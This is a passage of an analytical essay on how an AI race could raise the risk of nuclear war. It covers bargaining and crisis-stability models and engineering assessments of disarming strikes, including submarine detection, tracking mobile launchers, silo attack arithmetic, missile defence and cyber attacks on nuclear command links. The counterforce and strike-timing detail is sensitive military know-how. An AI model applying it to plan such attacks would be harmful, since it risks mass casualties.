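Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that for every extra percentage point of danger from its rival, each side accepts a half-point increase in its own chance of attacking by mistake. If one side's chance initially rises by one point, the spiral stops once that side's chance has risen by about 1.3 points in total and the other's by about 0.7. If each side instead responds to every extra point with more than a point of its own, the spiral has no natural stopping point.

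Both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. In a simple version of Schelling's model, two equally trustworthy sides restricted to identical systems would do best with no warning systems at all. But he saw that an agreement would be hard to enforce, because much depends on how long officers will wait to be sure of an attack, which a rival cannot observe.

AI could worsen this spiral. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that automation may help states find and attack nuclear forces, though it is more likely that other states will merely believe it does. They also expect the states least sure they could retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation, such as faster early warning or more automatic launch procedures. One country's progress in AI could therefore persuade another to adopt automation that makes accidental war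 more likely. AI can also produce false reports.

Schelling also noticed that a state may be better off without the ability to launch a surprise attack. In one example, a state faces a rival with a known 60% chance of attacking irrationally. If the state can achieve surprise, it will prefer to strike, the rival will anticipate this, and both will attack and end up with 0. If the rival can see that surprise is impossible, the state prefers to wait, and its expected result rises to 0.08. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A leader in AI might likewise benefit from proving that it could not use its systems for a disarming strike, though it would be much harder to show that software is limited in this way than to show a padlock.

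An attack is still unlikely in quiet times, when $q$ is close to zero and well below even a 20% threshold. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks that better prospects for a first strike would probably not tempt a government into a planned attack. He thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis, or at the start of a war, is the more likely danger.

### Expecting to win

Governments also go to war because they are confident of winning. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations "disagree on their relative strength". In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon showed how such a disagreement can prevent a settlement that both sides would otherwise prefer.

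His example is two states bargaining over \$100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them \$20 and gives the whole sum to the winner. If both think their chances are even, war is worth \$30 to each, and both are better off with any split that gives each more than \$30. If both are certain of victory, each insists on at least \$80, and \$100 is not enough to satisfy them both.

More generally, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs each expects from war, as shares of the stake. State A will accept nothing less than $p_A - c_A$, and state B nothing less than $p_B - c_B$. No division can satisfy both if

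$$p_A + p_B - 1 > c_A + c_B$$

Suppose one side puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the other at 0.6. These probabilities add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 more than is possible. If each side expects its losses from fighting to equal a tenth of the stake's value, their minimum demands are 0.6 and 0.5 of the stake. Those add up to more than the whole, so war becomes possible. If each expects losses of a fifth, the minimum demands fall to 0.5 and 0.4, and a settlement is still available.

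If each government expects to lose more in a nuclear war than the stake is worth, the right-hand side is greater than 2. The left-hand side can never be greater than 1, even if both governments are certain of victory, so there is always a settlement that both prefer to war.

Confidence becomes dangerous again when leaders believe they can escape retaliation. Suppose the damage from retaliation would be five times the value of what a state is fighting over. If its leaders are sure retaliation would follow, $c_A$ is 5. If an adviser convinces them that AI gives them a 98% chance of preventing it, $c_A$ falls to 0.1, about the level of a conventional war that does little damage.

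If only one side believes this, blackmail at first seems more likely than war, because the other side still expects terrible losses and should prefer almost any concession to fighting. But the other side may not know what its rival believes. If it thinks its own deterrent is intact, it will probably take the rival's threats for a bluff and refuse to give way. Fearon treats such mistakes about a rival's willingness to fight as a second way for private information to cause war. This second way seems more dangerous here, because it requires only one of the two governments to be overconfident about AI, while the other assumes that deterrence works as it always has.

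### Why governments cannot simply compare notes

Because war is wasteful, two governments that disagree about their chances of winning have reason to exchange information until they agree. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, but he lists three reasons why real governments may not. First, emotion can distort their judgement. Blainey gave this explanation, blaming "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Second, war is so complicated that competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Third, each government has secrets. Fearon counts only secrecy as a strictly rational cause of disagreement, and it persists because a government can gain by bluffing, so its rival cannot trust what it discloses.

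All three reasons apply to AI, and the problem of secrets is probably worse than with older weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same fighter planes over a military parade more than once to make its fleet look larger. Observers could at least see the planes, whereas the essay points out that satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a data centre has, but not what algorithms run there or what the resulting AI can do. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use, though spies could supply some of what satellites miss.

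Secret access to a rival's computers is even harder to use in bargaining. A state can display a new missile without losing it, but if it proves that it has broken into the network that carries launch orders, the rival will look for the intrusion and close it. The state therefore has to hide the access that makes it confident, and its rival bargains as if that access did not exist.

A disarming strike is also difficult because nobody can rehearse it. Air traffic controllers run their system every day and learn from its failures, but a strike on another country's whole nuclear force would happen only once. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chances, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. Suppose the strike had 1,000 independent steps and failed if any one of them did. If each step were 99.9% reliable,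 the strike would succeed 37% of the time. If each were 99.99% reliable, it would succeed 90% of the time. Without a full trial, planners could hardly tell which level of reliability they had. A careful leader would take this uncertainty as a reason not to strike. But no test could prove an overconfident leader wrong beforehand, and a precise-looking AI forecast might make that leader more confident.

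### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that two things have to happen before an AI race causes a war. The race must first give leaders a motive to use force, for instance by making them feel insecure or invincible. Deterrence must then fail, so that they decide force is a good idea despite the risks. At both stages, leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is or what it will do.

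Leaders may panic over a threat to their submarines that doesn't exist, and will stay calm about a real one they don't recognise. Mueller notes that Beijing might be content for American companies to reach AGI first, either because it expects to copy the technology and put it to better use, or because it doubts that Washington could control something a private laboratory had built. A Chinese government with those beliefs would have little reason to attack, even if AGI later turned out to be decisive.

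Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence because hostility between states is common but war is rare, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. This is a large exception, since many of the people who describe AI to governments are telling them that it has. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in war, but admits that Washington has relatively little influence over such claims. Companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to promise more.

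His point also implies a limit on what engineering can achieve. Even if experts established that no AI could find a well-run submarine fleet, this would stabilise a crisis only if both governments believed it and each believed that the other did.

### A long period of doubt or a sudden change

If mistaken beliefs are the danger, it matters whether a faster race would correct them. Kreps and colleagues include two essays that disagree about this. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, while the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks it is the speed of the race.

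Kreps bases her argument on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own protection makes others feel less safe, and they assume the worst if they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. With AI, private companies do much of the work on their own schedules, which makes signals between governments harder to read. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. She would therefore prefer faster development, provided that rivals could follow it through signs such as published test results and the scale of computing.

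Kreps also hopes that AGI would help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or a sanction might look to the other side. Rivals using similar simulations might come to expect similar consequences. But Fearon argues that forecasts of rare and complicated events cannot be tested properly, so leaders might not know whether an AI's predictions were better than their own or badly misleading. Mueller expects decisions about war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, since so many factors affect them and there are so few past cases. Kreps accepts that errors could build up over a chain of decisions if governments trusted such systems too much.

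Brundage argues that mutual assured destruction became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two armed forces, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can intervene.

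Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A 30-year period of ambiguity would give many opportunities for mistakes, but if the period lasts only a few years, shortening it achieves much less. Forecasts have since moved towards Brundage's view.

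Whether a faster race is safer depends on how much speed raises the annual risk of war. If a slow race carried a 1% risk each year for 20 years, the total risk would be about 18%. A three-year race would be safer if its annual risk were 5%, for a total of about 14%, but more dangerous if it were 10%, for a total of about 27%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that neither a faster nor a slower race is always safer.

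Brundage's argument currently seems stronger, because Kreps's depends on a degree of openness that a race discourages. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that a government hoping for a temporary lead would have reason to keep quiet. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that worry each of them. But her warning also applies to people who want to slow AI down, because governments that slowed it only in public and continued in secret would prolong the period of mutual suspicion.

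### Whether uncertainty makes leaders careful

One objection is that this doubt should make leaders cautious, because they are unlikely to stake their country on an AI-assisted strike that might not work. Fearon makes a similar argument about cyber attacks in Kreps and colleagues. A commander who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems cannot rely on any complicated operation. If both sides have this worry, it could make peace slightly more likely. The effect would weaken if one side could remove the enemy's intrusions from its systems while keeping its own intrusions in the enemy's systems.

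The first model supports the reply only in part. Suppose leaders think they are equally likely to lose 20 or 95 if they strike first. Their expected loss is 57.5, so they need to be 57.5% sure of an attack before striking. Doubt makes them more careful than leaders convinced that AI works, but less careful than leaders convinced that it doesn't. Growing uncertainty would therefore make nuclear powers that have long taken retaliation for granted more willing to strike first.

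Uncertainty about the rival is dangerous because a government that is unsure whether its missiles will survive has a reason to strike quickly. Doubt about whether its own first strike would succeed is a reason to wait, but leaders in a crisis may feel both pressures at once.

Uncertainty also makes accidental overconfidence more common. Suppose two governments estimate their chances of winning a conventional war, each is equally likely to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. In a quarter of cases, both will guess too high. If each overestimates by 0.05, their estimates add up to 1.1, and combined war costs of 0.2 still leave room for a deal. Overestimates of 0.2 each would bring the total to 1.4, which leaves no room. A wise government would correct for this by asking why its rival was so confident, but that is difficult if it thinks the rival is bluffing or is unaware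 of a secret weapon the government has.

Bracken adds that the performance of new military technology is very uncertain at first, and that no advantage lasts long because others copy or counter it. This might persuade a government that a lead in AI is not worth a war, but a government that already has a lead might conclude during a crisis that it will never have a better time to attack.

Theory cannot predict which of these effects would be stronger in a particular crisis. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's 1995 article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute ends in war and another does not is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The models can still show which changes make war more or less likely. Doubt about AI probably makes a planned attack in peacetime less likely, since the attacker can safely wait. It offers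 much less protection once a crisis has started and waiting seems dangerous too.

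## Engineering assessments: whether advanced AI could find and destroy a nuclear arsenal

The more of a rival's arsenal a first strike could destroy, the more tempting it looks in a crisis. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, do all of this at almost the same moment, and shoot down whatever the victim still managed to fire. Nobody knows what superintelligence could invent, but its weapons and sensors would have to obey physics, and somebody would have to build them. These constraints make it possible to assess the obstacles to each task.

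### How good an attack would have to be

Suppose an attacker fires at 100 launchers and has the same probability, $k$, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, so that missing one launcher does not affect the chance of missing another, the chance of destroying all 100 is $k^{100}$. If $k$ is 95%, five launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.6%. That chance rises to 37% if $k$ is 99%, and to 90% if $k$ is 99.9%.

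The attacker could also try to intercept the retaliation. If the victim fires 20 warheads and the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, they stop all 20 only 12% of the time. At 99%, they do so 82% of the time.

An attacker with both layers can tolerate mistakes in each. This idea is central to Pimpale's online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which argues in detail that a disarming strike is feasible. The table shows the chance that no warhead gets through if each of the 100 launchers holds one missile with four warheads.

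| Chance of destroying each launcher | No interception | 90% chance of stopping each warhead | 99% chance of stopping each warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 18% | 82% |
| 99% | 37% | 71% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 97% | over 99% |

A strike that would almost certainly fail by itself can therefore have a good chance of success if a strong defence backs it up. Even with an 82% chance of success, the attacker still has a nearly one in five chance of losing at least one city.

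These figures assume that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', which would not be true if the launchers shared a flaw. For example, every launcher might give off the same faint radio signal, with an even chance that the attacker has learned to recognise it. Suppose the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9% if it recognises the signal and 90.1% if it doesn't. The average probability is still 95%, so five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 45%. AI may be good at finding patterns shared by a whole force, so a force with several different types of weapon is safer than one with the same number of identical weapons.

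The attacker's forces can share flaws too. Firing two missiles at each target does not help if both contain the same software fault, or if one kind of decoy fools the system that chose all the targets. If the chance of some common failure is 10%, the attacker still has a 10% chance of disaster, even with nearly perfect weapons. Tests could reveal such a failure, but as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse this operation.

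Academic theorists and American governments also disagree about how much failure an attacker could accept. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most theorists see little point in destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American governments have long leaned towards "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarises her guests as saying that even a 95% effective strike would not change the stakes. That seems right for Russia, where 5% of deployed warheads is about 90, but it is less clear for a state with a few dozen weapons.

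### Finding submarines

Countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime, and an attacker could hit the others in port. The attacker would then have to find only a handful of boats at sea, and the United States has carried out such a search with some success. From the late 1960s its navy listened for Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the boats had to pass to reach the Atlantic. When longer-range missiles let those boats stay near home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships, tapped undersea cables and sent attack submarines to follow the Soviet boats. Pimpale quotes a commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s: "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

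Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but says the Americans never came close to being able to disarm it. Soviet submarines were also noisy and had to pass through narrow exits to reach open ocean, which helped the Americans track them. American submarines sail straight into open ocean, and modern submarines are much quieter. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer doubted that the US navy could reliably find even China's relatively noisy submarines at the start of a crisis.

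AI could help most by picking faint signals out of background noise and combining them. But each kind of signal has its own limit:

- **Sound.** Better software can extend the range of passive listening, but the ocean itself is noisy. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, can find even a silent boat at 50 to 100 km, but it also reveals the searcher's position.
- **Magnetism.** A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and Chinese researchers developed a detector in 2017 that might notice this from 6 km away. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector would have to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at 60 km.
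- **Wakes.** Radar satellites might spot traces of a submarine's wake on the surface, mainly if the boat is shallow or moving fast.
- **Light.** Laser light from a satellite can reach a submarine about 200 metres down, and Chinese developers are aiming for 500. Cloud blocks it, and sea ice blocks both lasers and radar.

Pimpale also hopes for small detectors of neutrinos, particles that every reactor emits and no shield can stop. Because neutrinos hardly interact with anything, one existing detector uses 50,000 tons of water. The proposed ways to make detectors smaller rest on speculative physics.

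The size of the ocean adds to these difficulties. To cover 10 million square miles, a navy would need about 230,000 magnetic detectors with a range of 6 km each, or about 3,300 vessels with active sonar that reached 50 km. A rich country might be able to field 3,300 cheap robotic boats, but each boat's sonar would reveal its position to an enemy, which could avoid, jam or sink it. Small underwater drones also run short of power, and it is hard for them to send messages without being detected.

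After finding a submarine, an attacker still has to hit it. Pimpale puts the lethal radius of a one-megaton nuclear depth charge at 2.25 miles, which covers about 16 square miles. A submarine moving at 10 knots could be anywhere in an area of 415 square miles an hour after the last sighting, so destroying it would take at least 26 such weapons. If the sighting were ten minutes old, one might be enough. An attacker therefore needs to track every submarine continuously until the moment of attack.

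The defender can respond without matching the attacker's technology. Its submarines can go deeper and slower, release decoys that play recorded submarine sounds, or lead a pursuer past friendly warships. Russia and China keep their submarines in home waters, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon reports a suggestion that a worried country could move its submarines into a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy navies. Pimpale's figure implies that an attacker would need roughly 2,000 one-megaton warheads to blanket Lake Superior, which is more than Russia has deployed. China's Qinghai Lake is much smaller, and a little over 100 might be enough, so the idea suits the United States better than China.

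Specialists disagree about whether technology is making nuclear forces easier to find or easier to hide. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones make them easier to find. Tom Stefanick, whose more detailed study both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, concluded in 2025 that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale replies that a state with a large lead in AI would get the new sensors without facing equally advanced countermeasures, and could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years.

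A thought experiment OpenAI published in February 2026 supposes that AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. Ten years would then bring a century of advances at today's pace. The United States is building a class of 12 submarines to serve for decades, and sensing science would have overtaken them before the last one was first deployed. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and it may be too high for this field because researchers have to test sensors at sea. Pimpale accepts that slow physical experiments would eventually hold back even an unlimited AI. If a rival did learn to find submarines reliably, the state that owns them could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, as Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

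### Tracking mobile launchers

Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines because they are large, they use roads, and radar satellites can detect them at night and through cloud. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep them in garrisons at known locations in peacetime, so a surprise attack could destroy them there. An attacker would need to track them once they had dispersed into the countryside after an alarm.

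The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy calls sifting such data a proven use of AI. Developers could train software to recognise missile launchers from the many published pictures of them, some taken at parades in Beijing. The software would then narrow the area that the United States would have to search and bomb.

The more often satellites pass overhead, the smaller the area that must be searched for a moving truck. A truck driving at 30 miles an hour can be anywhere within 15 miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square miles. After one minute, the area is less than one square mile. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, but the United States plans to begin launching a network for continuous tracking in 2028. Under continuous tracking, crews that now hide when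 a satellite is due would have no gaps in which to move.

Mobile launchers would have to stay under cover. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could cover a few hundred miles of remote road this way within months. The attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust leaking from these tunnels, and the defender might then seal and ventilate them or switch to electric vehicles. This would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one, but the attacker would still not know which part of the tunnel to hit. If a crew secretly chose one of ten tunnels at random, the attacker would have to destroy all ten.

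Decoys work in the same way. If 100 launchers travel with 400 convincing dummies, an attacker that cannot tell them apart needs 500 warheads, most of China's stockpile. Better AI would help the attacker tell them apart, but Lalwani cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's warning that AI could also help the defender design better deceptions. Launcher crews could also drive faster, which takes no advanced technology but makes accidents more likely.

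### Destroying silos and striking all at once

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so it needs accuracy and speed. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, says many countries have short- and medium-range missiles for which this radius is 50 metres, accurate enough for a five-kiloton warhead to be able to destroy a hardened silo. With a radius of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a target grows only with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, so an attacker that halves the miss distance can use a warhead about an eighth as powerful.

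Smaller warheads would mean fewer deaths. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton warheads used against American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people through fallout. Pimpale thinks very accurate weapons could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider an attack. The country under attack might not recognise this restraint, because it could not tell how small the warheads were as hundreds of missiles approached.

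The number of warheads still matters, because planners usually want two for each silo in case one fails. The United States could assign two to each of China's 320 new launchers and have over 1,000 deployed warheads left. China has about 620 warheads in total and would have to expand its arsenal before it could assign two to each of the 400 American silos.

Missiles in silos can't move, so their main protection is to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale argues that a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. If China's satellites can alert a command centre within four minutes, China's leaders would have about six minutes to decide, send the order and launch. Pimpale roughly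 estimates that a strike on the capital might delay the order by another ten minutes. Cyber attacks on command links might delay it further.

A delay is useful only if the attacker can find the remaining weapons in the meantime. Lalwani notes that British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister to open if they judge that the country has been destroyed. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew exactly where they were.

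The attack would also need months of secret preparation. The attacker would have to move several submarines close to the enemy's coast, ready its bombers and time everything to within minutes. If the enemy noticed, it would send its own submarines to sea and scatter its trucks, removing many of the easy targets. Pimpale regards this coordination as the largest uncertainty in the early part of the attack, and thinks AI could help with planning and secrecy.

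The attack Pimpale finds most feasible is therefore a surprise attack in peacetime, when a government has the least reason to start a nuclear war. Rivals fear each other most in a crisis, but that is also when they have the most weapons in hiding, so the danger is smaller than either the engineering or the crisis models suggest on their own. It would grow if a state kept its forces at base during a crisis for fear of provoking its rival.

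### Intercepting what survives

The United States has 44 interceptors for hitting long-range warheads in space, each with about a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead and their failures were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. One missile submarine can carry several times that many warheads.

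Decoys would remain a problem even if a defender bought more interceptors. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defender has about 20 minutes to tell them apart. Pimpale suggests hitting every object with a laser pulse that vaporises a little of its surface, which would nudge a balloon off course but hardly move a warhead. AI could also compare readings from many sensors, but it has to learn from examples, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data. Atmospheric drag later separates balloons from warheads, but by then the defender has less than 30 seconds left.

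Missiles have usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, which favours the side that fires them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives the example of a \$1 million missile and a \$10 million interceptor. The essay argues that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s.

In this example, a tenfold saving would only bring the cost of one interceptor down to the cost of one missile. If interceptors kept their 55% success rate, the defender would need three per missile for a 91% chance of a hit, so it would still spend three times as much as the attacker. It would also have to deal with missiles that carry several warheads and dozens of decoys. The saving would help the defender much more if its interceptors also became more accurate, and if the attacker had already lost most of its missiles.

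Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump's second administration is developing, includes a plan to avoid the decoy problem by attacking missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads and decoys. The interceptors would have to be in low orbit, where they cannot stay above one place, so most would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another online essay, says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many more for a missile that climbs faster.

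The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to how many missiles an enemy fires together from one place. A Chinese submarine carries 12 missiles, so stopping them all would take over 19,000 interceptors at the North Korean rate. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors per missile and proposes a constellation of 100,000. At that rate, stopping all 12 would take 120,000, so the constellation would have to rely on other defences to stop the rest, or on weapons that could sink the submarine after its first launch. Missiles from mobile launchers would be easier to stop, because each launcher carries only one and the launchers would probably be spread out.

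Estimates of the cost of missile defence differ widely. Winter-Levy says Washington has talked of spending around \$3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about \$20 billion, counting only construction and launch. This assumes that reusable rockets cut the price of reaching orbit from \$1,600 to \$100 a kilogram, and that each one-tonne interceptor costs about \$100,000. At today's launch price and the price per interceptor that a similar American project expected in the 1980s, the same constellation would cost roughly \$250 to \$310 billion. The United States could afford even that, since it spends over \$800 billion a year on defence.

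Time and visibility are probably greater obstacles than money. Pimpale estimates that building a defence against a weakened second strike would take three to five years, and does not expect any system to stop an intact arsenal. The Trump administration's estimate of three years for Golden Dome is generous, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. Nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a rival that saw them being launched could build more warheads, develop ways to blind the satellites' sensors, or sabotage the unfinished system.

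A rival could also avoid the shield. Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would push states towards other means of delivery, such as underwater craft released near ports or nuclear devices hidden in advance on enemy territory. Russia's Poseidon torpedo shows that states do react this way. Pimpale is unimpressed by Poseidon because it threatens only coasts, nobody outside Russia has verified its abilities, and sonar and torpedoes could protect the main ports. But at the 100 knots Russia claims, it would outrun most torpedoes, so defenders would have to be waiting in its path. To be safe from all these delivery methods, a country would need several new defences as well as a missile shield, and Fearon doubts anyone could estimate how well they would work together.

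### Problems that more intelligence might not solve

Finding an arsenal depends on sensor fusion, which means combining data from many sensors to locate and track targets. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that this task may be beyond any computer, including a quantum computer. Fearon summarises the reasons as missing information and problems too complex for any machine to solve.

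If two sensors each detect ten trucks, for example, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair up their readings, and a third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. With two sensors, a computer can find the best match quickly without trying every combination, but with three or more, nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. Extra computing power helps only a little, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of objects.

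This does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible, because an attacker could manage with a good approximation, and tracking software often finds one even when it cannot guarantee the best answer. The argument is stronger when the defender deliberately makes tracking hard. Decoys add objects to track, and if they move like real launchers, they also remove the clues that approximate methods use. Missing information is a more basic obstacle, since no computer can work out which tunnel a truck entered if the sensors recorded nothing that depended on the choice.

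Geist and his colleague Alvin Moon try to set out such limits more generally in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which covers physical laws and computational complexity. Winter-Levy is also sceptical of disarming strikes, but he would not go as far as Geist does about sensor fusion and puts more weight on the number of things that have to go right together. Limits of this kind rule out certainty, but they don't establish whether an attacker could reach 90% or 99.9%, and the arithmetic shows how much that difference matters.

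### Whether the leader can outrun the defender

Most of the countermeasures would work if the defender had time to put them in place. Winter-Levy identifies the main question as a comparison of two speeds, how fast AI progress gives the leader a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. Suppose the leader needs $b$ years to field a new system, its rival notices after $n$ years, and the rival then needs $r$ years to respond. The rival is vulnerable for

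$$n + r - b$$

years, or not at all if this is negative.

A satellite network might take three years to build. If the rival noticed after one year and needed six months to cover its roads, it would finish 18 months before the network was ready. New undersea sensors might also take three years, but Pimpale expects a new submarine to take at least five to seven, even with advanced AI. A rival that noticed the sensors after one year and needed six more years to build a submarine could be vulnerable for four years, unless decoys, new patrol areas or its other weapons protected it.

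Software could make a rival's arsenal vulnerable with much less warning. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could use better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, without building anything that others could see. If the rival discovered such a system two years after it came into use, and then needed only six months to respond, it would still have been exposed for 30 months. The best protection is to adopt cheap countermeasures before any sign of a breakthrough.

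Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead could become able to disarm its rival two to five years after starting work. Pimpale argues that AI would let the attacker design, test and improve systems faster than the defender could, so the attacker would have an answer to each countermeasure before the defender had finished building it. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI would do most programming. That date now looks late for AI programming, but faster programming does not by itself speed up factories. Pimpale's main technical doubt is about mass production, because much of what skilled factory workers know has never been written down for an AI to learn.

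The sceptics add that armed forces are slow to trust and adopt new systems. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it firmly enough to attack. The attacker would also need to be ahead in finding submarines, finding truck-mounted missiles and stopping missiles all at the same time, because a defender that caught up in any one of these areas could still retaliate. This seems a strong reason to doubt a two-year schedule against a large and varied force, but it is weaker for a country that relies on only one type of weapon, as Britain does with its submarines.

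*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts much of the sceptics' engineering argument but is less reassuring about the long run. It argues that deterrence survived earlier inventions partly because they arrived slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces. On this view, an arsenal gives a state time to build better protection, but a state without advanced AI cannot use that time well.

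The essay therefore ranks countries differently from a count of warheads. It argues that the United States would probably fail to disarm China. China has a smaller arsenal than Russia, but it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces, leaving Washington unsure of success. Russia has far more warheads than China but little AI of its own. The essay predicts that Russia would decline as other economies grow explosively, until it collapses or has to give way, perhaps without any attack. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier both to disarm and to pressure.

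The prediction about Russia is the most doubtful. Mesh tunnels, decoys and extra warheads do not require advanced AI, and Russia could obtain some AI from China, which would have good reason to keep another US rival armed. North Korea's weapons also still protect its government, even though Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea have an economic advantage over it of about a thousand to one.

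## AI systems in use: what they show about cyber attack and false warning

To attack a nuclear arsenal physically, a state has to find weapons that its rival is hiding. With a cyber attack, it could make those weapons useless without finding them, by keeping the rival from noticing a strike or ordering a reply. A cyber attack requires no new factories or satellites, so the rival might see no sign of the preparations. There is also more direct evidence about cyber attack than about submarine hunting or missile defence, because AI systems already find flaws in software and codes. Analysts have begun to use similar systems to write intelligence reports, and in 2026 one of these reports, which was false, nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

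### How a cyber attack could weaken retaliation

To retaliate, a state has to detect the attack, send an order and launch its weapons. An intruder could interfere with each step.

An intruder in the computers that process satellite and radar data could delete the signs of a launch. This would hurt a state that plans to fire its silo missiles before enemy warheads arrive, but it would not affect submarines at sea. The intruder would also have to falsify satellite and radar data at the same time, since American and Russian officers compare the two. Shutting the system down might be easier, but officers who lost their warning data during a crisis would have reason to expect an attack.

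An attacker could also cut the links that carry orders, or send so many false messages that crews stop trusting any of them. Crews that hear nothing act on the instructions they already have. A British submarine commander who lost contact for long enough would open the prime minister's letter, which might contain an order to fire.

Sabotage could also disable the weapons themselves, for example through altered software in a missile's guidance computer. A supplier might unknowingly deliver the altered software years in advance. But different types of missile would probably need different sabotage, and routine maintenance could remove the altered software without the attacker knowing.

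### Why a physical attack would have to follow

Most cyber attacks would leave the missiles and warheads intact. Technicians can restart computers, fit spare parts or switch to another radio, and a general can send an officer with orders by helicopter. The attacker therefore gains time, and must use it to destroy the weapons.

Suppose 20 mobile missiles survive an opening strike, and the attacker can find and destroy three an hour while their crews wait for orders. If the crews' communication links stay down for six hours, two missiles are left, but if technicians restore the links after four hours, eight are left. The attacker can't know in advance how long the repair will take, because that depends on spare equipment and improvisation it has never seen.

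The cyber attack and the missile strike also have to start almost together. If the links fail hours before the missiles arrive, the victim has time to disperse its forces. If the cyber attack fails when the missiles are already in flight, the attacker can't call them back.

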